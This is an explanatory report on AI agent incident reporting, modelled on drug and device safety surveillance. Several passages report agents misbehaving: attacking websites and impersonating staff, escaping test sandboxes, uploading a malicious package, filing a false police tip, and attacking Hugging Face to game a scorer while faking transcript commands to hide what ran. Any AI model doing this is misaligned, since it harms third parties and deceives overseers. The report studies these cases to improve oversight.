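In 1976 the British drug safety specialist William Inman proposed a list of reasons for not reporting, later known as the "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorted the findings of 65 studies under an expanded version of the list. The table gives the share of studies in which each reason came up and the average share of respondents who gave it.

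| Reason for not reporting | Studies | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86% | 38% |
| Lack of time, effort or interest | 85% | 33% |
| Belief that a marketed drug's serious harms are already known | 46% | 29% |
| Reluctance to report a mere suspicion | 45% | 27% |
| Belief that nobody could establish the cause | 34% | 34% |
| No form available | 34% | 37% |
| Fear of a lawsuit | 29% | 20% |

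People gave these reasons in surveys, some of which had response rates as low as 16%. None of the 65 studies described the people who didn't respond. Someone who ignores a questionnaire about reporting may well ignore the reporting form too, so the surveys could understate how often people fail to report because they aren't interested.

Two of the reasons rest on a misunderstanding, since a reporter needs only to suspect that the drug caused the harm, not to prove it. A bigger difficulty is that many clinicians never suspect the drug. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland* surveyed 132 health workers, 55 of whom had never filed a report. Of those 55, 78% said they would have reported a suspected reaction if they had recognised one. Some may never have encountered a reaction, but García-Abeijon and colleagues cite estimates that drug reactions cause 3.5–10% of hospital admissions,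 so many had probably seen one and mistaken it for something else. Legal duties to report and simpler forms don't help when nobody has recognised the harm.

### Late and hidden reports from manufacturers

Manufacturers are legally required to report adverse events and have staff to do it, but they still file some reports late. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined how well they met the FDA's deadlines between September 2019 and December 2022. Of more than 4.4 million reports, 13.6% were late, according to *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* in Becker's Hospital Review. Over two-thirds of the late reports, or roughly 400,000, arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

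The "one in three" in several headlines is a different measure. It combines late reports with those that had missing or invalid dates, which might have been on time (Schneider, 2025, *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data*). The study couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported. Three manufacturers sent about half of the late reports (Healthcare Purchasing News, 2025, *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events*), so a regulator could fix much of the late reporting by dealing with those companies. Frontier AI has few developers, so one company's poor reporting could distort the public record just as badly.

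For about two decades the FDA also let manufacturers keep many reports out of public view. To save paperwork, its alternative summary reporting programme let them send the agency a private quarterly spreadsheet of common problems instead of a public report on each event. A KFF Health News investigation found that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016, some involving surgical staplers. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon who had seen a stapler malfunction, surveyed leading surgeons and found that more than two-thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. He didn't know that stapler makers were exempt from public reporting.

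Manufacturers were not supposed to use the summaries for deaths, but some did. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 59 deaths wrongly reported this way, only eight of which appeared to have been corrected in later summaries. The FDA replied that these deaths made up 0.001% of the programme's reports and that it had revoked some exemptions over ineligible filings. The percentage is small because the programme took in millions of reports, and it would not reassure a doctor looking for deaths linked to one device.

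The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and, as Medical Device Network reports, released more than six million of the hidden reports that June. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions each quarter, but RRY Publications' *FDA Digs Up Hidden Adverse Event Data* notes that the new summaries are public. Before AI regulators let developers report minor control incidents in quarterly batches, they should ensure that the batches will be public and that someone will check them for serious events.

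### What raises reporting

A legal duty to report brings in more reports, including reports of near misses. About 2.9 million of the device reports that Everhart and colleagues studied described malfunctions, compared with 1.55 million injuries and 13,587 deaths. Manufacturers would probably not have volunteered that many malfunction reports. Clinicians in the United States mostly have no such duty. In 12 of the 65 studies that García-Abeijon and colleagues reviewed, some respondents didn't think reporting was their job.

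Convenience matters a lot to voluntary reporters. If the form is inside software that a doctor already uses, the doctor doesn't have to look for it, and the software can fill in the drug and dose automatically. Training also helps, but García-Abeijon and colleagues found that its effect fades, and they recommend repeating it. They also found that little had changed since their earlier review in 2009. Feedback could help too, since some clinicians said they had stopped reporting because they never heard what happened to their reports.

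Regulators can also ask patients directly. Inch, Watson and Anakwe-Umeh (2012) noted that a growing number of national schemes accepted patients' reports. Patients may notice symptoms that never come up at an appointment or that the doctor dismisses.

In Britain, a black triangle after a medicine's name warns that the drug is new, or that doctors are using an existing drug for a new purpose or giving it by a new route. The triangle usually stays for at least five years, and the regulator encourages people to report any suspected reaction to such a drug, however minor. This addresses the belief that only serious reactions are worth reporting.

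The triangle would be easy to adapt to agents. A developer could mark a new agent, or an old one that has just gained access to payments, and ask deployers to report every action they can't explain. Five years would be far too long for products that developers replace within months, but a mark that covered the first few weeks after each major change would still draw attention when the least is known. The form could be a button beside the agent's activity history that attaches the relevant steps, so users wouldn't have to describe what happened from memory.

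### Who notices an agent's harm

Users will notice some failures, such as an agent booking the wrong flight. But people use agents so that they don't have to watch each step, and someone who finds a strange charge two months later may blame the bank. The deployer might see a pattern in customers' complaints or in its own records, if someone there thinks to connect them to the agent.

Bystanders sometimes notice the harm an agent does. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of the research group Epoch AI for benchmark answers that didn't exist. They tried to attack its database and posed as named members of its staff. Trajectory then pointed them at a local copy of the site, but the agents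 realised what it was and twice returned to the real one. Both organisations published accounts. Epoch studies AI and knows what agents can do, but a small shop in the same position would probably have seen only some odd traffic, or nothing at all.

The developer's logs hold the best evidence, but someone has to look at them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found three in which a Claude model had got out onto the open internet (Fortune, 2026). The review missed a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, when it noticed a set that it had left out of the review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude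 reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is the closest AI equivalent of the studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, because it compares the results of an intensive search with what was already known. None of Anthropic's four break-ins had come to light before these searches, so under-reporting had been 100%. Four cases at one company are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they show that agents can enter other organisations' systems for months without anyone reporting it.

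In a letter to Anthropic about these tests, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or the evaluation firm Irregular had seen unexpected network traffic before July 23, whether anyone had kept network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. A regulator could ask every developer the same questions before an incident.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

The false tip an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police shows why it helps to measure time to detection separately from time to disclosure. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) dates the incident to late on July 18, when the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On the police department's page about unsolved murders, it filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description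 near the street named on the page. Its instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. On October 9 it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described the case without naming the police department. Detection therefore took 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told the police.

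The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, but that delay combines the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the tip with the nine it then took to report it. A reporting deadline would have affected only the nine days. To shorten the 72, Anthropic would have needed better monitoring, such as an automatic check for any test in which a model submits a form to a live website. A search for one kind of harm can easily miss another. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins and published the results 19 days before it discovered the tip.

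The police had the tip but no way to recognise that it came from an agent. Their system marked it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. To a detective, it would have looked like a vague message from a member of the public. This is the same failure of recognition as in the Finnish survey, except that training the detective would hardly have helped. If agents had to identify themselves and their developer when submitting a form, recipients could report them.

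### Adding up individual reports

A hundred similar odd results from an AI system might reveal a fault, even though one alone proves little. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report what happened to them. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and takes an agreed action if a certain pattern appears. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a government or a charity. For example, a hospital might learn from its staff that an AI note-taker often makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, and then warn clinicians and the supplier.

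This is narrower than an AI incident database. Existing databases mostly collect news events about many different systems, so counting entries reveals little about any one system. Dai and colleagues use the American vaccine reporting system as a working example of their method, and know of no public equivalent in mainstream use for AI.

Their argument begins with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users complained on social media that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicines. OpenAI had not caught the problem in advance, and it withdrew the update after about a week. The complaints spread because the fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or shocking posts. A fault that affects a small group in a dull way would not get the same attention. Publicity can also inflate the number of reports.

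Dai and colleagues also describe a study of posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to grow substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and someone monitoring the forum could have spotted the change almost as it happened. The researchers had no usage data, so they couldn't establish whether GPT-4o caused the growth or how common such use was. Still, the study suggests that systematically collecting public posts can provide useful information.

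For AI agents, the method should work best when customers know which system they dealt with. If a shop's refund agent fails whenever someone has paid partly with a gift card, each customer sees only one unexplained refusal, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the complaints. The method would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because a person has to suspect an AI system before reporting it.

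### Safe harbours and the loss of evidence

Even a company that knows about a harm may hesitate to describe it fully. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, so it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. This is the argument for the safe harbours that GovAI wants to try.

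Aviation has the best-known example of protecting people who report safety problems. Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, runs the system for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, and removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it to NASA within ten days, the regulator will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. In practice it encourages reports of near misses.

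It is less clear whether AI developers need the same encouragement, but fear of lawsuits probably matters more for them than surveys of clinicians suggest, because a developer reports on its own product while clinicians usually report on another company's. In those surveys, fear of lawsuits ranked well below other reasons for not reporting. Deadlines that start at discovery also discourage companies from searching their logs, since they don't have to report harms they haven't found. Some protection for companies that search and report what they find would offset that.

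If the law kept incident reports secret, victims would suffer, because someone harmed by an agent often has no evidence except what the developer holds. The Philadelphia police would probably never have known about the false tip if Anthropic had not told them. California's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the Hugging Face attack depends largely on what the company knew beforehand, which a court might never find out if the reports were secret.

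An AI law could borrow a compromise from American hospital law. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, courts generally can't obtain the analyses that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations, but they can still obtain the original medical records. An AI law could protect a developer's analysis of a near miss while leaving the agent's logs open to courts. Victims would still lose something, since the logs of several hundred agents are hard to interpret without the developer's explanation, so the protection should probably cover only near misses, roughly as it does in aviation, and only if the developer has preserved the logs. Where someone was harmed, the regulator could reduce the fine for a developer that reported promptly, without limiting what the victim can claim.

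### Channels that don't depend on developers

The White House has begun to set up a process for AI companies to report incidents to federal officials. Hoefer writes that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing it. The process would still rely on companies to find and admit their own failures.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover everyone who supplies or uses an agent. If a business downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, the model's developer can't see what goes wrong. They also argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and strong standards for documenting and limiting conflicts of interest.

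An outside channel can also make companies more candid. Neely argues that no law required either organisation to publish in the Trajectory case, and that the certainty that the other would publish kept each of them candid. This is plausible, but it is only one case, and both organisations could improve their reputations by being open. In its own report, Epoch proposed that evaluators get consent before a test, actively monitor it and report fully afterwards.

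The main objection, which Gailmard and colleagues raise against broad reporting duties, is that many reports would be of poor quality. Members of the public will blame agents for things that people did, and they rarely have the logs needed to tell the difference. An independent body could reduce this problem by having developers search their logs when a report comes in. Given the web page, the exact time and the text of a message, a developer could check whether one of its agents had sent it. The Philadelphia police had all three on the night of July 18. The independent body would need the power to make developers search and answer. If someone has downloaded a model and runs it privately, the developer may have no log to search, and a bystander's report could be the only record that anything happened.

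## How a report becomes an attributed case

A report of harm starts as somebody's suspicion. Before a regulator can use it, staff must check that it is complete enough, merge it with other reports of the same event, describe the harm in standard terms and judge how likely it is that the product caused it. The FDA's drug database received more than two million reports in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2011 (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026, *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*). AI incidents don't yet go through a comparable process, though agents' logs would make some of it easier.

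### One drug report

In an invented case, a 62-year-old man starts a new blood pressure tablet while finishing a course of antibiotics. Ten days later an itchy rash covers his chest. His doctor examines the rash, stops the tablet and files a report, and the rash clears within a week.

The report has the patient, reporter, suspect drug and event that every case needs. An assessor also needs the details that Balendran and colleagues list: the dose, the treatment dates, the batch number, the reason for the prescription, any other medicines and the outcome. The other medicines matter most here, because if the doctor left out the antibiotics, the tablet would be the only suspect drug.

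The man may also report the rash himself, and the manufacturer may send its own report after hearing from the doctor. Staff compare ages, dates, drugs and events to avoid counting one rash as three. Updated versions of a single report are easier to remove because they share a number. Lopez and colleagues kept only the most recent or most complete version of each report.

A coder then translates the doctor's words into terms from MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which has five levels. The lowest level contains everyday variants such as "itchy rash", and each variant belongs to a preferred term, here "rash pruritic". Analysts usually count preferred terms, but they can also combine them into broader groups and, at the top level, into 27 classes such as skin disorders. The 55,177 cases from which Lopez and colleagues drew their sample contained 9,168 different preferred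 terms.

### Judging the cause

In causality assessment, an assessor weighs all the available evidence to judge how plausible it is that the drug caused the event. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) notes that assessors of individual cases mostly rely on clinical judgement, alone or with a standard tool. One such tool is the WHO-UMC scale, from the World Health Organization and its monitoring centre in Uppsala.

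| WHO-UMC category | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing fits, nothing else explains the event, it eased plausibly after the drug was stopped, and it is a clear-cut drug effect. If necessary, a second exposure brought it back |
| Probable | The timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and stopping the drug helped |
| Possible | The timing fits, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
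| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, and something else explains the event |
| Conditional | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining it |
| Unassessable | The information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can complete it |

Stopping the drug is called dechallenge. If the harm fades as the drug leaves the body, the drug becomes more suspect, although many rashes fade on their own, and a death or a birth defect can't fade. Giving the drug again is called rechallenge. If the harm returns, the evidence is stronger, because a coincidence would have to happen twice. Doctors rarely rechallenge on purpose, since it could injure the patient again, which is why much of the evidence comes from people who restart a medicine by accident.

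The Naranjo scale turns similar reasoning into ten questions. An unknown answer scores zero.

| Question | Yes | No | The rash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 |
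| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | −1 |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did its severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did the patient react similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

A total of 0 or less means doubtful, 1 to 4 possible, 5 to 8 probable, and 9 or more definite. The rash scores 4, so the tablet is a possible cause. Without the antibiotics, it would score 7, making the tablet a probable cause. If the man then restarted the tablet by mistake and the rash returned, the score would rise to 9, or definite.

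These numbers are less exact than they look. Lopez and colleagues compared experts' scores for 1,562 drug–event pairs with those a junior assessor gave after reading AI-written rationales. The final categories matched in 79.4% of pairs. Scores for whether something else could have caused the event matched in 85.4% of pairs, but the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. This implies that chance alone would have produced a match in about 80% of pairs.

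### A deleted customer database

Suppose an online furniture shop uses an agent that a software company built on another developer's model. One evening the shop's owner tells the agent to "clear out the old test accounts". The agent deletes the entire customer database, and the owner reports it the next morning.

The four minimum items carry over easily: someone harmed, a reporter, a suspected agent and an event. For the rest, the table lists some of the hospital AI counterparts that Balendran and colleagues proposed, and the last column applies them to the shop.

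| Drug safety | Hospital AI, in Balendran and colleagues | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Drug, dose and batch number | Version, hardware and software | Model version and the software company's release |
| Other medicines | Other systems that affected the result | Database, tools and any other agents |
| MedDRA | Shared terms for data and models | Shared terms for what the agent did |
| Dechallenge and rechallenge | Tests that try to reproduce the error | Re-runs from just before the deletion |
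| Check for other causes | Ablation, which isolates the component at fault | Re-runs with one component changed or removed |
| List of known side effects | Table of known harms by seriousness and frequency | Published list of the agent's known failures |

Their report form has no field for an agent's instructions or permissions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, come closer to what the shop needs. They sort causes into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as an unclear task, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. To test for all three, an investigator of the deletion would need:

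- the exact model version, because a developer can change a model without changing its name
- all the instructions, including the software company's standing instructions, which the owner may never have seen
- the tools the agent could use and how the software described them to it
- its permissions, especially whether it could delete records without confirmation
- the surrounding software, which might have cut off a warning before it reached the model
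- logs of every action and result, with the model's written reasoning if it exists

No single party has all of this. The owner knows the request, the software company has the standing instructions, and the developer has the model. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers and deployers keep such records and give them to investigators on request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that logs should include messages between agents, so that investigators can follow an error from one agent to the next.

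Duplicate reports are a problem here too. For the same incident, the owner might report lost data, the hosting company a strange command, and a customer a vanished account. A run number shared across their records would connect the three reports. Deciding what counts as one case is harder when many agents act together. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700, and anyone comparing totals would need to know which rule the database used.

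### Batch numbers for agents

A batch number identifies medicines made in the same production run, so a regulator can trace a contaminated batch. Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier. One part gives the manufacturer and model, and another can give the lot, serial number or expiry date. A hospital can use the serial number to trace an individual implant.

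*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) similarly distinguishes partial identifiers, which mark a group of agents, from unique ones. A model version is like a batch number, since thousands of shops may be running the same one. To find which copy deleted the database, investigators would need something closer to a serial number. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes linking each agent's unique identifier to its model version and configuration and recording the identifier in every log entry, which would identify both the group and the individual agent.

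An identifier in a private log doesn't help an outsider, though. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that Hugging Face could see the attack and OpenAI could see strange activity in its own tests, but the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI. The paper calls for a protocol that would let a victim submit evidence of an interaction and have the responsible company trace it to a particular run. Agents would not have to reveal their operators all the time.

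China has built a version of this protection into a national identity system for agents. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that hides an agent's identity from every business and reserves disclosure for a legally authorised body. This protects users' privacy, but a shop whose database was deleted by an agent would have to wait for that body to act before the agent could be identified.

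*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed activity logs to trace harm, but *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole chain when one agent delegates work to another. According to the update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to judge whether agent identifiers would work at scale or resist tampering. Someone who runs a downloaded model could remove the identifier, much as a drug counterfeiter can print a false batch number, so identifiers will mostly help with accidents at companies that cooperate.

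### Words for what happened

MedDRA terms mostly describe what happened to the patient, and the cause is assessed separately, whereas AI incident vocabularies often code the event and its cause together.

The largest recent example is *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Many of the cases concern chatbots and fake sexual images rather than agents, but the method would work for agents too. The researchers gave each incident one code for harm to an individual and one for wider harm, though reports of 112 incidents were too vague for the individual code. They also assigned each incident a single primary failure mode, the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

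After a pilot, two team members coded each remaining incident independently and then settled their disagreements. The team measured agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failure modes. The usual threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failure modes as provisional. Coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, because the difference depends on someone's intentions.

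One of their cases shows how a single cause code can omit a possible contributing factor. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms and the cause as a reliability failure. They noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, but didn't code this as a cause. The dataset therefore can't show how often a missing human check contributes to harm. It also doesn't record the developer or deployer, so a regulator couldn't use it to compare products.

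METR (2026) instead rates agent incidents on two scales: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and what it did to hide its actions. These scales suit research on misbehaving agents, but they would miss much of what matters to the shop.

| Vocabulary | What it codes | The deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| OECD definition of an incident | Broad kinds of harm | Harm to property, if data counts |
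| Jiao and colleagues | Individual harm, wider harm and one failure mode | Damage to business operations, with a debatable failure mode |
| Ezell and colleagues | System, contextual and cognitive causes | Excessive permissions, a vague request and a misunderstanding |
| METR | Overreach and deceptiveness | Low on both, if the agent made an honest mistake |

A version of MedDRA for AI agents should probably start with plain event terms, such as "deleted data outside the task", that a shop owner could choose without knowing the cause. Investigators could later add one or more causes. An organisation would also need to maintain the terms, and regulators would need to require their use, as they do with MedDRA.

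### Running it again

The database's records may quickly show that the agent sent the delete command, and the WHO-UMC category would then be "certain". To know what to fix, the software company would still have to find out whether the model, the request, the permissions or something else caused the agent to send it, which is harder.

Simple dechallenge is useless here because switching the agent off won't bring the data back. But if the logs are good enough, investigators can recreate the moment before the deletion and run the agent from there 100 times on a copy. Suppose it deletes everything in 30 runs, but in only two when the request lists the test accounts by name, and in about 30 again when investigators restore the original wording. This would be good evidence that the vague request contributed, and the experiment harms no one. Removing the permission to delete would reduce the number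 to zero whatever the model's faults, so that result would show only that the permission made the harm possible.

Anthropic has run such experiments on break-ins by its own models. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Researchers reran it from just before it committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. It acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside its test environment in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. In another test, the model abandoned its original upload route only after a line stated explicitly that the host was live on the public internet.

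A sincere mistake about the simulation therefore doesn't fully explain what the model did. Anthropic first described the break-ins as closer to operational failures, but later said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Such revisions are a good reason to label an early assessment "conditional".

Re-runs also show that a single run can be misleading. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. An assessor with only the original transcript would have thought the model more cautious than it was.

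The method has limits. In Anthropic's longer re-runs, another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and its answers may have differed from the real ones. The transcripts already contained bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more. In the shop's case, web pages the agent read may have changed since. If several agents were involved, investigators would have to re-run them together, and small differences in one could change what all the others did.

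A re-run also requires the original model. US drug manufacturers must keep reserve samples of each batch, generally for a year after its expiry date. Developers could similarly keep retired models available to investigators, and regulators could include this in the data-preservation rules that GovAI wants.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which covers the Hugging Face break-in, is the fullest outside reconstruction of an agent incident so far. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on an unsanctioned message board.

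The investigators traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and so worked out which agent started the board, which one found working Hugging Face credentials, and when hundreds of others joined in. They checked their coverage with a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model. Most of the rest, perhaps all, were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

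They also found a likely motive. Many of the agents had hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The agents had already worked out the answers another way, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. This suggests removing impossible tasks as a practical fix, but it doesn't explain why the models were willing to attack another company.

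Some of the evidence was unreliable. Agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. These were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes. Drug assessors rarely face evidence altered by the product under investigation. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' deception too charitably.

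Limited access left larger gaps. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, the main suspect, and restricted access to it, so METR couldn't query or re-run it. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how well safeguards had worked, and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR said that the report noted any redaction important to its conclusions. OpenAI did widen access when asked. The investigators first received about 285 transcripts and significantly revised their report after getting the rest.

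The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, which could take weeks or months. Even the six-day version used about $400,000 of computing credits, so investigations like it will be reserved for the worst cases. For a deleted customer database, a regulator might ask the companies involved for their logs and a hundred re-runs. If the companies had kept neither the logs nor the model, the regulator would probably have to classify the case as unassessable.

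## Finding suspicious patterns in reports alone

A single report rarely shows whether a product caused a harm. But if one drug's reports mention liver failure far more often than other drugs' reports do, somebody should investigate, even if every individual case is doubtful. Disproportionality analysis automates that comparison. It doesn't require figures on how many people took each drug, so it is easy to run but also easy to misread. Regulators use it to decide which cases to read first. The arithmetic would work just as well for agents, but nobody yet has suitable reports to run it on.

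### One table, two ratios

Suppose a regulator holds 10,000 reports about AI agents. Of these, 400 are about one product, agent A, and 12 of those 400 concern destructive deletion, in which an agent erases data it should have kept.

| | Destructive deletion | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other agents | c = 60 | d = 9,540 | 9,600 |
| Total | 72 | 9,928 | 10,000 |

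The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the harm's share of one product's reports by its share of all other products' reports:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (12/400) / (60/9,600) = 3% / 0.625% = 4.8

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares, dividing reports of the harm by reports of anything else:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad/bc = (12 × 9,540) / (388 × 60) = 4.92

The two results are close because deletion is rare in both rows. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the odds ratio could vary by chance:

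exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] = 2.62 to 9.22

Almost all of the interval's width comes from the two smallest counts, 12 and 60, so adding thousands of unrelated reports to the database would barely narrow it.

Analysts then need a threshold for raising an alert. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the most common thresholds. For the PRR, an alert requires a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared value of at least 4 and at least three reports. This rule goes back to a 2001 paper by the statistician Stephen Evans and two colleagues. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what would be expected if the product and the harm were unrelated. A value of 4 or more would arise by chance a little less than 5% of the time. Agent A's value is 27.1, well above the threshold.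 For the ROR, an alert requires the lower end of the interval to exceed 1 and at least three reports.

### Shrinking the ratios from small counts

If agent A and deletion were unrelated, the expected number of deletion reports about agent A would be 400 × 72 / 10,000 = 2.88. For a little-used agent, it might be 0.01, so a single report would be 100 times the expected number. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) notes that this ratio of observed to expected reports varies widely by chance when counts are small.

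The information component (IC) deals with this by adding half a report to both numbers before taking a base-2 logarithm:

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)] = log₂(12.5/3.38) = 1.89

An IC of 0 means there were as many reports as expected, 1 means about twice as many, and 2 means about four times as many. The usual alert rule requires the lower end of the IC's 95% interval to be above 0. Agent A's lower end is 0.91, using the approximation in *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer*.

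For the little-used agent, the added halves reduce the ratio from 100 to about 3, and the lower end of the IC falls well below 0, so there is no alert. If 1,000 reports had arrived when 10 were expected, the raw ratio would also be 100, but the same adjustment would only reduce it to 95. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage because it pulls ratios based on little evidence towards 1.

William DuMouchel's method uses the database itself to decide how much to shrink. It assumes that every pairing of a drug and an event has a true ratio that nobody can observe, and first estimates how those true ratios are spread across all the pairs. That spread becomes the starting assumption for each pair, and the pair's own reports then revise it. In a simplified version, where the spread follows a gamma distribution (a family of curves for positive numbers) with parameters α and β, the average estimate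 for a pair is

(observed + α) / (expected + β)

Setting both parameters to 0.5 gives the IC's adjustment. DuMouchel's full method fits a combination of two gamma distributions to the data, which allows most pairs to cluster together while a few lie far out. The FDA uses a version of this method, and an alert usually requires the lower end of a 90% interval to be at least 2. There is no figure for agent A from this method because it requires the counts for every agent and every kind of harm.

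### Why a ratio is not a risk

Specialists call a result above the threshold a signal of disproportionate reporting, but it is only a statistical alert. It becomes a signal in the ordinary sense once someone has checked that the harm is new and that the individual reports make a causal link plausible. Many alerts fail this check. A database covering 500 agents and 200 kinds of harm would contain 100,000 agent-harm pairs. Even if no agent were related to any of the harms, the lower end of a 95% interval would exceed 1 for about 2.5% of the pairs with enough reports to test, which could produce up to 2,500 false alerts.

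A PRR of 4.8 also doesn't mean that agent A is 4.8 times as likely to delete data. The database doesn't record how many tasks each agent ran, and the ratio depends on what else people report. If the developer fixed half of agent A's other faults and the 388 other reports fell to 194, the ratio for deletion would rise to 9.3, even though the agent had become safer. For the same reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using these ratios to compare the safety of drugs, and they are unsuitable for ranking agents too.

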